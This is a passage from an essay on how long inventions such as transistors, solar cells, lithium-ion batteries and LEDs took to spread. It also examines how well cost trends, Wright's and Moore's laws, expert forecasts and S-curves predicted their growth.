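Even among successful inventions, the lag varies greatly. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the car took more than three times as long as LCD television to become widespread. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) describes studies of 34 industrial innovations by Edwin Mansfield and Stephen Davies. The time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption ranged from 2 years, for tin cans in American breweries, to 52 years, for a technology in British textile mills. Apart from differences between industries, the cost of installing an innovation and the profit firms expected from it explained most of the variation. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

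Those firms were choosing among products that already worked. The four histories also cover the years before a working product existed, when other causes could matter more. The table gives a judgement on whether each proposed cause lengthened the delay.

| Proposed cause | Transistor | Solar cell | Lithium-ion battery | LED lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing material or process | briefly | partly | yes, until 1985 | yes, until 1993 |
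| Too few buyers willing to pay more | no | yes | for cars | no |
| Cheap or improving incumbent | in home electronics | yes | for cars | yes |
| Need for new infrastructure | no | only recently | for cars | no |
| Long life of existing equipment | a little | a little | for cars | a little |
| Too little government support | no | yes, especially 1985–1994 | perhaps for cars | little |

### Testing the causes

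LEDs are the clearest case of a delay caused by a missing material, since nobody could make a white LED without a bright blue one. Lithium-ion batteries needed a safe anode, which Akira Yoshino made from carbon. The transistor needed better crystals, but Bell's researchers were growing them within about a year of the invention. A missing material doesn't explain most of solar power's delay, because almost all of the important improvements to the cell existed thirty years before it supplied 1% of the world's electricity. The time it takes to find a material also depends partly on how many people are looking, and most laboratories had given up on gallium nitride, the material needed for bright blue LEDs, by the mid-1970s.

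All four technologies had some buyers who would pay extra. The technologies differed in how much those buyers bought and whether they wanted the same improvements as the mass market. The US government bought nearly half of American semiconductors, by value, in 1960. Phone makers wanted battery cells that held more charge, an improvement that also made car batteries cheaper. But satellite builders wanted solar cells that could survive in space, and oil companies wanted a few watts of reliable power for warning lights. Neither group needed solar electricity to be nearly as cheap as grid power.

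The incumbent's price was a much bigger obstacle for solar power than for transistors, but purchase prices alone can mislead. The $60 LED bulb of 2012 cost 120 times as much as an incandescent one, yet eight years later LEDs made up nearly half of the lamps in American homes. LED prices fell quickly and each bulb saved electricity, so Mansfield's two variables account for the spread of LEDs better than a comparison of shop prices does.

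Incumbent materials can also improve. *The Quiet Revolution in Materials Manufacturing and Production* (Eagar, 1998) reports that metal prices had halved in real terms in 30 years, and that the price of structural steel had halved in a single decade. Steelmakers had cut the share of poured metal they wasted from over 30% to less than 10%. Partly as a result, advanced ceramics, composites and alternatives to silicon sold much less than enthusiasts had predicted in the 1980s. At a forum recorded in the National Academies' *Setting the Scene*, Thomas Weber of the US National Science Foundation said that a material tends to improve when another threatens to displace it. His example was silicon, which gallium arsenide had not displaced despite many predictions that silicon would be replaced.

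Of the four technologies, LEDs faced the strongest competition of this kind, from compact fluorescents. Vacuum tubes improved too, but even RCA's miniature Nuvistor needed a heated filament.

Railways show how much infrastructure can matter. Grubler and colleagues compare how long different changes took to go from 10% to 90% of their final level in the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
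|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
| Improving existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 and 44 years, in two phases |
| Building all transport networks | 80 years | 80 years |

The similarity is striking for two such different economies, although the track improvements were not the same (treated sleepers in one country and electrification in the other). LED bulbs and phone batteries also spread fairly quickly, and both could use existing sockets. Electric cars need public chargers and have spread more slowly than phones did. Rooftop solar panels can use the existing grid, but solar power took longer than any of them. Grid connections became a serious obstacle only once panels were cheap.

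How long existing equipment lasts sets a minimum delay, even when every buyer of new equipment chooses the new technology. Grubler and colleagues report that all new American cars had catalytic converters within a year of regulators requiring them, but it took 10 years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one, and 20 years for 98%. Electric cars face the same limit. LEDs face a shorter one, because most incandescent bulbs burn out within a couple of years. The long life of power stations can explain only the later part of solar power's delay, because before 2000 hardly anyone chose solar panels even when building new power stations.

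Government purchases helped most when a product worked but was still expensive. Military orders helped transistors in this way, and Japanese and German subsidies helped solar panels. Buying more red LEDs in 1975, however, would not have solved the technical problem of making blue ones. Grubler and colleagues note that three energy technologies with unusually short formative phases (catalytic cracking of oil, nuclear power and jet aircraft) all emerged around the Second World War, when military users were insensitive to price and firms shared intellectual property. The transistor similarly had military buyers and cheap licences from AT&T. Lithium-ion batteries are the main counterexample, because camcorder and phone makers created the first large market without such help.

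Several of these causes acted one after another. Electric cars first needed a safe battery and then a cheap one. What now slows adoption is that most drivers already own a petrol car that still works.

### The twenty-year rule for new materials

Transistors, solar cells and LEDs depended on better semiconductor crystals, and lithium-ion batteries on new electrode materials. *Bringing New Materials to Market* (Eagar, 1995), an article in *Technology Review*, gives a rule of thumb that a new material takes about twenty years to get from discovery to large-scale production. It cites nine examples, the earliest from the mid-nineteenth century. An estimate presented at the National Academies forum was similar, at 15 to 20 years, compared with 2 to 5 years for a new consumer product.

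Eagar used the rule to explain why venture capitalists avoid materials companies. An investor who wants a 16% annual return needs each dollar to grow to about $2.10 after five years, but $19.50 after twenty.

Alexander King, the founding director of an American research centre called the Critical Materials Institute, objected that nine slow cases can't show that twenty years is normal. A proper test would cover every material developed in a laboratory, including the many that never sell. King offered some faster cases:

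| Material | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium-iron-boron magnets | discovery, 1984 | commercial production, 1986 | 2 |
| Aluminium-cerium casting alloys | conception, 2014 | commercial use | 3 |
| Tin-silver-copper solder | invention, 1994 | worldwide standard, 2006 | 12 |

King also mentions a stiffer aluminium alloy that Apple introduced in 2015, a year after customers found that they could bend the iPhone 6 by hand, but nobody outside Apple knows when work on that alloy began. King chose these cases because they were fast, so they can't show how long the delay normally is, and neither can Eagar's. The delays are also measured to different points. The solder's twelve years run until the whole electronics industry had adopted it, while the magnets' two years run only until production began.

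King's explanation, which is more useful than the list, is that the fast materials met a need manufacturers already had, while Eagar's slow ones offered new abilities that no existing product required. For example, makers of the older samarium-cobalt magnets were having trouble with production, and the European Union and Japan were restricting lead in solder. Adoption is also faster if manufacturers can use the new material with their existing equipment. The lead-free solder melted at a slightly higher temperature, but electronics firms could allow for that in their next designs.

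King recommends involving manufacturers early for the same reason. His institute was considering 12 materials for efficient lamps until a manufacturer ruled out nine in a short review. A National Academies committee found that user demand drives most of the new materials that succeed, such as demand for lower costs or for products that meet new regulations.

The delay can be long when a technology has little use and short once a customer needs it, as happened with toughened glass. The American company Corning tried to sell a very strong glass called Chemcor in the 1960s but found little use for it. When Apple wanted a tough screen for the iPhone, Corning returned to that work and had Gorilla Glass ready in 2007.

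LEDs fit King's explanation only after 1993. People had wanted more efficient lamps for decades, and some LED researchers already had lighting in mind around 1960, but they still had to work out how to make blue light. Nichia was selling white LEDs within three years of having a bright blue one, and phone makers soon needed small white lamps for colour screens.

The lithium-ion battery is similar. Portable electronics needed lighter batteries, Sony could make electrodes with its tape-coating machines, and the first sale came only six years after Yoshino's 1985 design. But Exxon had wanted a better battery for electric cars in the 1970s and couldn't make a safe one. An existing need seems to shorten the time from a working material to a product much more than the time it takes to find that material. King's cases mostly start after someone had found one.

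### From grams to tonnes

A material that works in the laboratory may still be a long way from a product. Ben Reinhardt's essay in Works in Progress explains why. A laboratory may make less than a gram of a new material a day, while a factory has to make more than a tonne. Researchers can publish the result from their best sample, but a factory needs nearly all of its output to be good. It also needs a process that runs continuously, preferably on standard equipment.

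Some faults appear only at this larger scale. A battery material may give off a poisonous by-product in amounts too small to detect when chemists make only a few grams. Laboratory tests can hide other faults. Researchers often test a new anode with a practically unlimited supply of lithium, but the same anode may wear out quickly in a real battery, where lithium is limited.

Companies usually build a pilot plant next, which might make 100 kilograms at a time. This is enough for certification, a long series of tests to show how a material behaves under heat and pressure and how it fails. Aircraft makers and other customers who would pay the most also tend to demand the most tests, and start-ups often run out of money at this stage. Standards and outdoor test sites funded by the US government helped First Solar prove that its panels were reliable, according to Engel-Cox and colleagues. The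 panels contained cadmium, a toxic metal whose use the European Union restricted, so the company also relied on publicly funded safety research and set up a recycling programme.

The full-sized factory is the most expensive step. A typical carbon fibre plant makes 1,500 tonnes a year, and investors want to know who will buy it all. But few customers will buy a material while it is expensive, and it stays expensive until someone makes it in large amounts. Aerogels, which are extremely light and insulate very well, remain rare for this reason. The National Academies forum described a similar problem with testing: designers won't choose a material that hasn't been tested in service, which can't happen until one of them chooses it.

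Carbon fibre ran into both problems. Manufacturers first sold it as home insulation, at low profit. In 1968 Rolls-Royce tried it in aircraft engine blades, but the blades broke easily on impact, and the failure contributed to the company's collapse in 1971. Carbon fibre's first famous success was the golf club shaft. Golfers will pay a lot for a lighter club, and they take much less risk with a new material than an airline does.

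*Beating the System* (Musso, 2005), an MIT thesis on the history of the major plastics, found that technical faults and the difficulty of changing production caused most of the delays. The cost of the plastic and competition from other materials mattered much less. A firm that moulds polyethylene combs can make polyethylene buckets in almost the same way, but a maker of wooden picnic tables who changes to plastic has to replace sawing with moulding and bolts with parts that snap together. Plastics therefore tended to start in small, simple products, such as acrylic road reflectors, before they won a large market.

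Musso studied plastics that became cheap and common, so the sample leaves out any material that stayed too expensive to sell. Reinhardt's account fits solar cells better, because they worked well for decades before most people could afford their electricity. Musso's account fits Sony's battery, which was expensive but suited the company's machines and its customers' products.

### Fast and slow energy transitions

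Energy researchers have had a similar argument about selected cases. Sovacool's *How long will it take?* challenged the common view that changes in energy use always take many decades. It lists ten changes that took 16 years or less. Nine were rises from 1% to 25% of a market, and the other was a decline, Ontario's closure of its coal power stations. Grubler and colleagues replied that these cases had special advantages. The table shows some of them.

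| Change | Years from 1% to 25% | Advantages, according to Grubler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Oil in Kuwait | 2 | very small market |
| Bottled-gas stoves in Indonesia | 3 | free stoves, subsidised gas |
| Power stations that also supply heat, in Denmark | 3 | heating networks already existed |
| Efficient controls for office lights in Sweden | 7 | simple replacement that saved money |
| Improved cookstoves in China | 8 | simple replacement with health benefits |
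| Natural gas in the Netherlands | 10 | small country, convenient fuel |

Most fast transitions were substitutions, in which people replaced one device or fuel with another and changed little else. Many also happened in places that adopted a technology late, after other countries had spent years developing it. Car ownership, for example, grew throughout the twentieth century in the United States, but in Japan most of the growth happened within a few decades. Late adopters also often use less of a technology. In the 1990s, Japan had only slightly more cars per person than the United States did in the 1930s.

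Grubler and colleagues also object to Sovacool's measurements. Brazil's flex-fuel cars dominated new sales by 2009 but made up only 40% of registered cars in 2010. They are less convincing when they say that Sovacool halved the transition times by stopping at 25% instead of the usual 50%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows 33-fold between 1% and 25% adoption and 99-fold between 1% and 50%, so reaching 50% takes ln 99 / ln 33, or 1.31, times as long. With the 50% threshold, Sovacool's cases other than Kuwait and Brazil would take about 4 to 21 years, which is still much less than the 47 to 69 years that Western European countries needed for large changes in their energy systems in the twentieth century.

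Some of these markets were also large. Indonesia's programme reached about 216 million people and China's almost 600 million. But both programmes succeeded, and Grubler and colleagues note that India had made no comparable change in cooking fuels despite many programmes.

Sovacool and Geels, in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, answered that different parts of an energy system change at different speeds, and that researchers should study how falling costs and better technology speed up adoption. The two sides disagree less than it first seems. Sovacool's cases show how quickly a country can adopt a working, affordable product. They provide little evidence about how long it takes to develop one, and solar power and LED lighting spent most of their time in that stage.

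There is some evidence that replacements for existing products spread faster than products that create a new market. Gross and colleagues found a median lag of 27 years for five replacements and 35.5 years for four new products. However, they count the mobile phone as a replacement, although it needed a new network of masts. If it is counted as new, the medians become 25.5 and 29 years, a small difference for a sample of nine products. The cash machine, which they class as new, had a shorter lag than every replacement except LCD television.

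Solar power could substitute for other sources of electricity, but this also did little to speed its adoption while it was expensive, because grid customers had no reason to pay more for the same electricity. Electric lighting, by contrast, needed power stations and wires that didn't yet exist, but it was so much better than gas and kerosene that it supplied 80% of America's artificial light within 25 years.

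## Could the growth and falling cost of these technologies have been forecast?

Once a technology was in regular production, a forecaster could have predicted roughly how fast its cost would fall, though forecasts ten to twenty years ahead would often have been off by a factor of three or more. It was much harder to predict how much of it people would eventually buy. For solar power, the best-known official projections did worse than a simple extrapolation of past costs.

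### Forecasts made at the time

In 1956 Dukat, the Raytheon manager, doubted that makers of home electronics would use many silicon transistors, partly because germanium seemed better in every respect except heat resistance. By 1972 silicon outsold germanium eight to one by value. Dukat had described the transistors of 1956 accurately, but Bell researchers had only just discovered that silicon's oxide could serve as a mask in manufacturing.

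Some forecasts of transistor sales were too low and others too high. Dukat thought sales could double in 1956, from 3.6 million, but they rose to about 13 million, according to *Transistor Growth* (Gernsback, 1957), an editorial in an electronics magazine. The editorial also gave the industry's forecast for 1959, which was 125 million. Manufacturers sold 36 million in the first half of that year. Even if sales in the second half had matched those in the first half of 1960, the total for 1959 would have been only 96 million.

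Gernsback did not believe "for a moment" that the transistor would ever supplant the tube. But he suggested that some transistors might one day cost 10 cents, which is about what American firms paid for imported ones a decade later. Other forecasters had written off the American tube industry many times by 1963, according to Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (1963), yet manufacturers sold as many tubes in 1966 as in 1962.

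Time's *Transistor Transition*, published around 1958, reported that experts expected semiconductor sales of $350 million in 1960. Shipments that year were $542 million, 55% more. They also expected sales of more than $1 billion in 1967. That forecast was probably closer, since transistors and chips brought in about $670 million in 1968, and diodes and rectifiers would have added a few hundred million.

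Sperry Rand's 1956 prediction that magnetic amplifiers would replace transistors was an expensive mistake. The company had won a contract to build the LARC, a very fast computer, for a government laboratory by February 1958 at an estimated cost of $2.85 million. History of Computer Communications reports that its engineers started with magnetic amplifiers and had to redesign the machine with transistors. The LARC took until 1960 and cost $19 million.

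Gordon Moore's forecast for computer chips was much more successful. In 1965 Moore, then at Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975, when it would reach 65,000. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, points out that Moore expected manufacturers to use much larger chips, with components no smaller than those of 1965. Manufacturers did make chips larger, but they also made the components much smaller. By Moore's own calculation in 1975, the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960. He then predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years, but the number of components on memory chips went on to double about every 18 months.

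Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, and turning that into a forecast of cost takes further assumptions. Flamm supposed that every three years manufacturers put four times as many components on a chip and halved the area of each. The chip's area would then double. If a given area of silicon always costs the same to process, the cost per component halves every three years, a fall of 21% a year. Prices actually fell by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. Memory prices fell by 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, by 20% a year from 1985 to 1994 and by 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998.

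Official projections for solar power were consistently too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects projections of the cost of solar electricity made by the International Energy Agency (IEA) since 2001. Even the IEA's optimistic projections were much higher than actual costs, and the agency also underestimated how much solar capacity the world would install.

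The computer models behind much climate policy did no better. Nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the cost fell by 80%, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

The modellers reasonably call these figures projections, because each one assumes particular policies, but even those that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress were too high. Many of the models already included Wright's law, under which solar power becomes cheaper as more of it is built. To stop the models from switching to solar power implausibly fast, the modellers limited its growth and set minimum costs for it. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums.

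Extrapolating different published rates gave dates between 2009 and 2027 for lithium-ion cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour. Cells still cost roughly $200 in 2018. Storage packs, which include housing and electronics as well as cells, cost $89 in 2026 after a 23% rise, according to Joule Post, which implies a price of about $72 in 2025. The earliest date was therefore at least nine years too early, and the latest was about two years too late, or more.

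For LEDs, Roland Haitz forecast in 2000 that the cost of a lumen would fall tenfold every decade. An LED bulb cost $64 per thousand lumens in 2012 and costs about $2.50 now. That is a 26-fold fall in 14 years, close to the 25-fold fall implied by Haitz's rate. But the match depends on starting with an unusually expensive bulb. Measured from a 2013 bulb that cost $16 per thousand lumens, the fall is about sixfold, compared with a forecast of twentyfold. Bulbs also contain electronics and packaging that Haitz's forecast does not cover.

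### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = c₀ × (x / x₀)^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and w measures how steeply cost falls as x grows. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w), so a rate of 20% corresponds to a w of 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings of cumulative production reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, of its starting value, a fall of 89%.

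Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024, which is easy when a technology is new but eventually becomes impossible. Solar panels went from one megawatt to one gigawatt in about ten doublings, and from one gigawatt to one terawatt in about ten more. The world now has almost three terawatts. Another ten doublings would bring that to about 3,000 terawatts, enough to generate roughly a hundred times the electricity the world uses today.

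The main alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

where t is the number of years and m is the rate of decline. This formula takes no account of production. The two laws nevertheless give the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, because w is then equal to m/g, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out. For example, the output of solar electricity grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades while its cost fell by about 10% a year. That implies a learning rate of about 18%.

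The laws diverge when growth slows. The table uses a learning rate of 20%.

| Yearly growth of cumulative production | Years per doubling | Yearly fall in cost | Years until cost has fallen by 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 | 10% | 21 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6% | 38 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 3% | 73 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6% | 142 |

Suppose production of a technology has been growing by 40% a year and its growth then drops to 10%. Moore's law predicts that in 20 years the cost will be 11% of today's, while Wright's law predicts 54%. A forecaster who uses Wright's law must therefore also forecast production, which may be harder.

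### How well the two laws would have worked

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data available at a given past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped a formula that combined the two laws from the comparison because it forecast very badly, even though it fitted past data well.

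Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of these technologies, so it is not surprising that the two laws gave similar results. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the two laws.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a year of unusually high prices raises the forecast for every later year. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error of a forecast is

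K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from getting the trend wrong, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With yearly shocks of about 15%, as for solar panels, a typical ten-year forecast from five yearly changes is wrong by a factor of 3.2. With 33 yearly changes, the factor is about 1.7.

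Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors agreed well. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that technologies had improved slightly more slowly than forecast.

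*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which adds production data, forecast only slightly better than Moore's law. When one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

Some of these researchers' forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their method gives a middle estimate of $0.25 for 2025, with a 95% range from $0.05 to $1.23. Chinese panels sold for about $0.07 that year, adjusted for inflation, near the bottom of the range. That price was unusually low, so the middle estimate was somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

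Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They said large solar plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents in 2020, about 2.3 cents in 2025 and 1.3 cents in 2030. In 2025, electricity from large plants cost an average of 4.4 cents, according to Dardour and Zamora (2026), or roughly 3 cents after adjusting for inflation since 2009. The forecast was a little too optimistic, but well within the expected error.

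The 2030 forecast looks more likely to be wrong. The average cost of solar electricity rose from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Dardour and Zamora expect it to fall more slowly up to 2035 than in the past decade. To reach the forecast, it would have to fall by about 15% a year until 2030. Panels are now such a small part of the cost of a solar plant that even free panels would not halve the plant's cost.

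A single bad year means little, however. The price of lithium-ion packs has fallen by an average of about 15% a year since 2010. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. A technology improving as fast as battery packs, with shocks typical for that rate, would have a 13% chance of a price rise in any year, or about two rises in 16 years. Battery packs had two, in 2022 and 2026. That is no more than chance would produce, although IT之家 reports that Evelina Stoikou of BloombergNEF takes the latest rise as a sign that the industry is maturing.

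### Extrapolating the price of solar panels

These tests pool many technologies, so they can hide how badly a trend fails for one of them. The table applies Moore's law to the solar prices and costs given earlier, in 2015 dollars per watt. The first forecast extends the 1956–1973 trend (a fall of 17% a year), and the second extends the 1980–2001 trend (a fall of 9% a year).

| Year | Forecast made in 1973 | Forecast made in 2001 | Actual |
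|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $29 | | $29 |
| 2001 | $0.60 | | $4.08 |
| 2012 | $0.08 | $1.46 | $1.08 |
| 2017 | $0.03 | $0.91 | $0.39 |
| 2025 | $0.007 | $0.43 | $0.07 |

The actual figures mix manufacturing costs with selling prices, but the errors are far too large for that to explain them. The 1973 forecast was accurate for seven years and then became much too optimistic, because the easy savings from rejected wafers and simpler packaging had run out and the market stayed small. The 2001 forecast was too pessimistic because Germany and then China created a much larger market. Someone in 2001 who used Wright's law and correctly predicted the market's growth would have done better, but few people expected that growth.

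Early transistor prices would have misled a forecaster too. The average price fell by only about 5% a year between 1955 and early 1959. Continuing that trend gives $1.90 for 1966, when the actual price was 66 cents.

### Experts compared with models

Experts could in principle see such changes coming, since they know about new factories and laboratory results before these affect prices. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests whether they do. It compares the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with experts' earlier estimates and with forecasts from four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. Each model forecast used only data from before the forecast date.

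The models forecast costs more accurately than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the research institutes involved. The experts generally gave narrower ranges, so they were also more confident. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies.

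Six technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and the researchers warn against concluding that models always forecast better. The same climate policies and cheap Chinese manufacturing helped several of the technologies, so the five underestimates are not independent pieces of evidence.

Experts may also have social reasons for caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost in ten years. Solar power systems did become about 80% cheaper between 2010 and 2020.

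Experts seem to be more useful when they instead rate how complex a technology is and how much manufacturers must adapt it for each site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers use these ratings to find similar technologies and look up how quickly their costs fell. In a test on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method helps most with new technologies, which have too little history for either law.

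### Forecasting costs to 2050

Way and colleagues added random shocks to Wright's law and used it to forecast the cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water). They first tested the method on past data. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which had a short and erratic record.

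In these tests the researchers gave the model the actual production figures for later years, so the results show how well Wright's law predicts cost when future production is known, which no real forecaster can count on. Way and colleagues acknowledge this and compare scenarios instead of forecasting production. In the fastest scenario, solar, wind and batteries keep growing for about a decade at somewhat less than their long-run rates, and fossil fuels disappear from the energy system by around 2050. They estimate an 80% chance that this scenario would cost less than keeping the present energy system, even without counting climate damage.

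In that scenario, solar electricity in 2050 would cost between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour, with 95% probability. Even the top of that range is below the 2025 average of $44, though the two figures are in dollars of different years.

It is too early to judge a forecast for 2050, but the results from the first years are mixed. World solar capacity grew by about 30% in 2025. At a learning rate of 20%, that should have lowered the cost of solar electricity by 8%, but the cost rose by 2%. A gap of ten percentage points is well within the normal size of a yearly shock. Slower growth may matter more. If installations fall to 612 gigawatts in 2026, as SolarPower Europe expects, capacity will grow by only about 20% that year, less than half the long-run rate. Dardour and Zamora report that the installed cost of large battery storage systems fell by close to 30% in 2025, a year before the jump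 in storage pack prices.

### Does making more cause the price to fall?

The most serious objection to Wright's law is that it may reverse cause and effect. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year because of discoveries in another industry, and cumulative production grows by 40% a year because people buy more as it becomes cheaper. A graph of cost against cumulative production would show a nearly perfect 20% learning curve, even though making more had no effect on the cost.

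The direction of cause and effect matters for forecasting only if something disturbs the pattern, because both laws work either way as long as demand keeps growing as before. But a government deciding whether to subsidise a product needs to know whether extra production causes the fall in cost. If it does, the subsidy brings cheap products sooner; otherwise the government buys a lot of the product while it is still expensive, without making it cheaper.

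Way and colleagues accept that production does not lower costs directly. They treat it as a rough measure of the effort that goes into a technology, including research. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated their calculations with Moore's law. That result supports their cost forecasts but not the argument for building quickly, because under Moore's law costs fall just as fast if the world waits.

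Studies that break costs into parts provide better evidence. One attributed about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs to a growing market. Nagy and colleagues also found that a formula based on yearly output did worse than Wright's law in short-term forecasts. They take this as a sign that manufacturers learn from experience as well as saving money through larger factories. So production probably lowers costs, but by less than a learning curve implies if we credit production with the whole fall.

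Even a correct learning rate can give very different forecasts, depending on whose production is counted. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, where it is unclear whether manufacturers in one region learn from production elsewhere. Suppose European firms have made 1 gigawatt of some device and the whole world has made 100, and that Europe then makes another 7. If firms learn only from European production, their cumulative output has doubled three times, and at a 20% learning rate the cost falls by 49%. If they learn from the whole world's production, the same 7 gigawatts lower the cost by 2%.

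### Technologies that never became cheaper

The tests also favour technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, gas-turbine power and nuclear electricity. Most of the remaining technologies were chemicals. They chose which technologies to drop using the whole record, including years that their tests then treated as the future. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. Data are also easier to find for products that sold for many years.

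The researchers partly answer this by showing that their main results did not change when they left out various technologies, and their forecasts always include some chance that costs will rise. But they estimated that chance from technologies that improved, so it is probably too low for a technology with a short record. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies do not get steadily cheaper. For example, capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels costs as much as ever after 50 years of commercial use.

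Physical limits could also end a trend that has lasted for decades. Gambhir (2021) mentions material shortages and maximum efficiencies as reasons why costs might stop falling. Silicon solar cells have a maximum efficiency, and every panel needs some glass and metal, but it is hard to know in advance how low costs can go. Modellers who guessed a minimum cost for solar power have so far set it too high.

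Picking which inventions will succeed is harder than extending a trend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record with its lists of breakthrough technologies, probably because the magazine emphasised scientific advances. The paper suggests watching for components that are already improving quickly, as chips were for decades.

### Why early S-curves mislead

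Forecasting how widely people will use a technology means estimating the ceiling of its S-curve. The table shows two logistic curves that start at 1 unit and have the same initial growth rate (b = 0.3), but very different ceilings.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 15 | 48 | 83 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 |

After five years the two differ by 3%, less than the gap between published figures for the world's solar capacity. Even after ten years, one unusually good or bad year could hide the difference. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* adds that the growth of small products such as solar panels and heat pumps is particularly hard to project, because it depends on many non-technical factors that vary between countries.

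Curve-fitting programs also tend to set the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, explains that they make the curve flatten as early and as low as their settings allow. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, usually by giving more weight to recent data. It also shows that growth can come in steps, using American COVID-19 cases between March and July 2020, which followed one S-curve to a plateau and then began another.

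German solar installations also slowed sharply after 2012 as the government cut subsidies. An S-curve fitted in 2015 would probably have put the ceiling not far above 40 gigawatts, less than half the capacity Germany had ten years later.

The shape of the curve is another assumption. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists the Gompertz curve as the main alternative to the logistic. On a Gompertz curve, yearly additions peak when the total reaches about 37% of its ceiling, compared with half on a logistic curve. If yearly world solar installations did peak in 2025, with almost 3,000 gigawatts in place, the logistic curve would give an eventual total of about 6,000 gigawatts and the Gompertz curve about 8,000. Both figures will be far too low if 2026 turns out to be a pause like Germany's.

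## What do past delays say about an invention still in the laboratory?

For an invention that nobody has sold, a forecaster can look at how long earlier inventions took to reach widespread use and how many failed. Cost trends can't help, because there are no prices or production figures to extend. The record of earlier inventions gives only a rough starting point, which the forecaster can adjust using what is known about the invention itself. For an invention that is now 17 years old, a reasonable first estimate is a 13% chance of widespread use within the next nine years.

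### From past lags to a probability

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of past cases to use as a guide. The numbers here are illustrative, but they roughly match the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, which took a median of 32 years to go from invention to widespread use, defined as a fifth of their peak use.

The forecaster also needs to know how much the lags vary. A lognormal distribution suits them, since a lag can't be negative and a few are very long. In this distribution the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, so a lag of more than twice the median is as likely as one of less than half the median. The example uses a standard deviation of 0.4 for the logarithms (the 13 actual lags give 0.37), which puts about two-thirds of lags between 21 and 48 years.

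These lags cover only successes. Suppose for now that half of all inventions eventually become widespread. Of 1,000 new inventions, we would then expect the following:

| Outcome | Inventions |
|---|---|
| Widespread within 17 years | 28 |
| Widespread after 17 to 26 years | 122 |
| Widespread after more than 26 years | 350 |
| Never widespread | 500 |

An invention that is not yet widespread after 17 years must be one of the 972 left after the first 28. Of those 972, 122 become widespread in the next nine years, or about 13%.

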